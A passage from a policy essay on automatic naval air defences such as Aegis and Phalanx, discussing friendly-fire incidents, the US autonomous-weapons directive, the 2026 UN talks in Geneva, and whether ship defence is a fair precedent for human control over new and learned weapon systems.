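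US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also worried that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing incidents that make the United States lose access to foreign bases. The naval record supports the first concern better than the second. Ships have hit friendly forces several times, but none of the accidents in the earlier sections happened because an enemy manipulated the software into attacking a friendly target.

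Some proposals would widen the directive's scope. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that "autonomous weapon system" should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. Aegis has long divided this work between two computers, one choosing targets and the other managing the missiles. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

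A Senate panel has approved more specific requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists human supervision, a way to end an engagement, a fail-safe that returns control to people, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records would have helped the inquiry into Iran Air 655, which could not recover what the captain and his advisers had called up on their consoles.

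### The talks in Geneva

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Delegations have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. A group of government experts had a mandate until the convention's review conference in November 2026. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding.

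Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the delegates at the UN talks spent hours of the night on a few words and finished before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that they settled on "develop" because some would not accept "negotiate". The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said in Anews' *UN sees progress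 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding treaty was still possible.

It is harder to say exactly who opposed what. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, blames Russia for deliberate obstruction and says US diplomats looked for a compromise without committing to a treaty. It lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says European states supported or were open to a new protocol. It describes China and Iran as supportive too, although in 2023 *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, had named both among the countries resisting a binding instrument.

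The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others. Both proposals would probably restrict ship defences against missiles rather than ban them. However, the Red Cross's ban on unpredictable weapons could also cover such defences, because Aegis operators have found it hard to predict how their doctrine statements interact.

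Some states reply that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It already requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The naval cases partly support this view, since most of the mistakes were misidentifications that crews already had a duty to avoid. But these general duties don't specify how a navy should test a doctrine statement or how much time an operator needs for a veto.

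Campaigners also doubt that a government will keep to a policy it can rewrite. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that would not let the military use its products in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected that condition in February 2026. A treaty would be harder to change, but one negotiated outside the convention, like the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, would bind only the states that joined.

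### What counts as control over an attack

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British group Article 36 with putting "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate. Article 36 wanted the law to require such control over individual attacks. The US directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

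Whether a ship's weapons are under meaningful human control depends largely on what counts as one attack. Suppose a captain turns the key to green during a raid and Auto-Special fires at 12 missiles. If the response to the whole raid is one attack, the captain decided to start it and can stop it with the key. If each launch is a separate attack, nobody decided to make any of them, and the crew had only a veto. Two governments could therefore both endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about whether a ship in service since the 1980s meets that standard.

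### The argument from precedent

Ship defence can also serve as a precedent for other weapons. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

- Ships have used automatic engagement for decades.
- Human supervision kept it acceptable.
- People can supervise new weapons in the same way.

If all three hold, new autonomous weapons do not need a special ban. The directive does not go that far. It exempts ship defence but requires senior officials to review most other autonomous weapons, so it does not treat experience at sea as applying everywhere.

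Navies have had equipment that can engage targets automatically for decades. It is less clear how much crews have used automatic fire, since they often kept it switched off until they expected an attack.

Even a clean record over a fairly long period would leave a lot of doubt about how often mistakes happen. A fleet might log 1,000 hours in automatic mode, with friendly or civil aircraft nearby, without a mistaken shot. If mistakes happen at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−1000*r*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.003, so the fleet could rule out only rates higher than about one mistake every 330 hours. The actual record isn't clean, since *Jarrett*'s Phalanx hit *Missouri* while in automatic mode.

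The argument that supervision kept automatic fire acceptable depends on operators being able to veto mistaken shots, and the naval record offers little evidence that they can. None of the accidents or battles in the earlier sections includes a reported case of an operator vetoing a mistaken automatic shot in time. This doesn't prove that vetoes fail, because crews may have made successful ones that were never publicly reported.

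Human approval did not guarantee safety either. People approved the shots that destroyed Iran Air 655 and probably approved firing on the jet that *Gettysburg* hit. Supervision may have prevented worse outcomes, and Captain Rogers held fire once before he shot at the airliner. But the record is too thin to show that supervision, rather than the narrow use of automatic fire, kept deaths down.

The weakest premise is that new weapons can be supervised in the same way as Aegis. An Aegis crew works a few steps from the consoles and the key, and can consult several sensors and radios. The operator of a distant drone or uncrewed boat depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The 2012 directive addressed part of this problem by barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if they lost the link.

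There may also be too few people to supervise the weapons. According to CSIS, a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine can take three to six people, and software is the only way to reduce that number. But with fewer people, each supervisor has more weapons to watch. Jorgensen and Strub's crews took 57 seconds on average to identify a friendly aircraft. At that pace, ten operators would need nine and a half minutes to check 100 targets, even if they divided the work perfectly. If the weapons attacked within two minutes, the operators could check only about a fifth of the targets.

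### When supervision is only nominal

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Bode and Watts accept that automatic air defence has a long history but regard it as a bad precedent. They examined 28 air-defence systems and several well-known failures, including the loss of Iran Air 655. They cite a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that 89 states operate such systems.

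In their view, decades of building and using these systems have gradually reduced human control in particular situations. A person still sits at the console, but has less time and information, and understands less about how the software reached its result. If governments treat this arrangement as normal, weak supervision becomes the standard for new weapons. An essay published by E-International Relations makes the related claim that military practices can change what people accept as a proper use of force without any formal decision.

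The experiments and accidents support the first part of this argument. Chinnis's participants did worse when they had to find the computer's doubtful labels among many others, and Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust the symbol on the screen. The claim that control has declined over time is harder to prove. The crews in the 1950 exercise, before automation, decided every shot they took, but they had no control over the attackers they never plotted. Missiles also became faster as automation grew, which would have shortened the time for human judgment anyway.

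Scharre's *Army of None*, published three years earlier, offers a reply. Scharre contrasts Aegis crews, who set their own rules, with Patriot crews, who inherited theirs. The contrast implies that control depends on how a service prepares its people and settings, and that automatic fire can therefore still carry out a captain's intentions. The Tornado shootdown fits this contrast well, because the Patriot crew had inherited the rule that matched the aircraft.

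But Scharre's evidence about Aegis comes largely from instructors at a training centre, away from combat. The crew of *Gettysburg*, also an Aegis ship, lacked much of the information that careful preparation is supposed to provide. The case shows that the good practice Scharre describes cannot be assumed on every ship. It doesn't show that Auto-Special is unsafe, because the captain approved the shots. Bode and Watts could accept Scharre's contrast and still ask who checks that each crew meets the standard.

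Watts uses the record more practically in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. He told a UK parliamentary committee that weapons with autonomous functions are already in widespread use and that Britain should learn from them. He also recommended that Britain align its definition of autonomous weapons with those of partners such as the United States. The definition would then include ships' automatic modes, and governments would have to decide which limits are appropriate for those modes.

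### Is ship defence a special case?

A second objection is that automated naval weapons, even if acceptable at sea, are not a precedent for autonomous weapons elsewhere. A close-in weapon fires at missiles near its own ship, often over open water and for a few minutes at most. A weapon that hunts vehicles in a city for an hour will encounter far more objects that it should not attack, and its operator can't know in advance where it will fire.

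Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a single standard of human control for every autonomous weapon. They think less strict control may be enough for certain defensive systems and for weapons in very limited surroundings. This would let navies keep their automatic defences but stop governments from citing those defences to justify weapons used among civilians.

The objection is strongest for Phalanx firing at a sea-skimming missile. It is weaker for Aegis, which can engage aircraft tens of miles away in airspace shared with airliners and friendly jets. The special case has also grown since 2023, because the directive now exempts networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vessels. Several ships and drones protecting one another over a wide area for weeks may still meet the directive's conditions.

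An essay in War on the Rocks challenges the demand for human control. It cites ship self-defence as a task that a system may do better without a person in the loop, and warns that control can be an illusion. This argument is convincing when a missile is seconds away, but less so when the main uncertainty is what the object is. *Hessen*'s crew had minutes to identify a slow drone, and software that fired faster would not have helped them determine whose it was.

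### Setting the rules and stopping a shot

People can control an automatic weapon by deciding before a battle what it may attack and by stopping it during the battle, and these two methods catch different mistakes.

| | Rules set before battle | Veto during battle |
|---|---|---|
| Time to think | Hours to months | Often less than a minute |
| Information | Intelligence, air routes and test results | The track on the screen |
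| Reach | Every track that meets the conditions | Usually one track, or every weapon at once |
| Mistakes it can prevent | Those somebody foresaw | Those somebody notices in time |
| Common weakness | Limits that are too broad or out of date | A busy operator or a misleading display |

When a ship faces the fastest missiles, people have to exercise most of their control before the attack. The illustrative ship in the first section had four seconds between opening a track and its last useful launch. An operator can do almost nothing in that time, but the captain could have spent a week choosing the speed and height limits.

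Setting rules in advance is not enough when something unexpected happens. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch approach to human control because it could leave a weapon unrestrained after deployment, which they find especially troubling where civilians are present. A friendly jet with a broken transponder poses the same problem for a ship. Rules cannot prevent the transponder from failing, so the crew needs either a rule that requires consent before the system engages such tracks or a veto with enough time to use it.

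Captains can set a ship to fire automatically at very fast, low tracks and require consent for slower ones, as in the earlier Aegis example. This depends on someone keeping each mode within its intended use. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. On an Aegis ship, one button can activate the whole saturation package. This flexibility is useful in an attack, but the limit on automatic fire is then only as reliable as the orders that set it.

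### What carries over to learned systems

Some lessons from ships apply however engineers write the software. People need time to notice a mistake, whether the program follows a list of conditions or uses a neural network. A missing IFF reply is weak evidence of hostility if the receiver has been failing. When most aircraft in the area are friendly, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, and this is as true of a learned classifier as it was of Patriot.

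A physical switch like the Aegis key can also be used in weapons that run on neural networks. The control is crude, but no one needs to understand the network's weights to operate the switch.

Crews could also test a learned program against ordinary traffic with the key on red, as Aegis crews test their doctrine statements, but they would have to repeat the test after every update. A crew would need about 90 days without a false engagement to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than one a month. During the Red Sea campaign, the navy used its feedback loop about once every eight days. Replaying recorded traffic would save time, but only if the recordings included the rare failures that matter, such as a friendly jet whose transponder had stopped working.

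The control that captains gain from writing doctrine statements transfers much less well to a weapon that relies on a network. With no written limits to adjust, a captain may be able to choose only how high the network's danger score must be before the ship fires. Raising that threshold would make the weapon fire less often, but the captain still couldn't say which kinds of aircraft it would no longer fire at. This weakens Scharre's case for Aegis, which rests on the crew putting its own intentions into the rules. Engineers could recover some of the control by adding written limits, such as a block on automatic fire at anything slower than 400 knots, whatever its score.

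A naval system's years of safe service do not automatically show that it will be safe after engineers replace its written rules with a learned program. That replacement changes the part that selects targets, even if the radar, missiles and consoles stay the same. The Senate panel's proposed records would let investigators rerun the program on the same data and see whether it made the same choice, but they might not show why it made that choice.

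The 2023 directive requires testing after software changes and calls for technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. For most autonomous weapons, a substantial change to the algorithms also triggers a new senior review. But a ship's defences can remain exempt if an operator supervises them and they still defend crewed ships against materiel targets in urgent or saturation attacks. The navy could therefore replace the written rules in an automatic mode with a learned program without review by the three senior officials.
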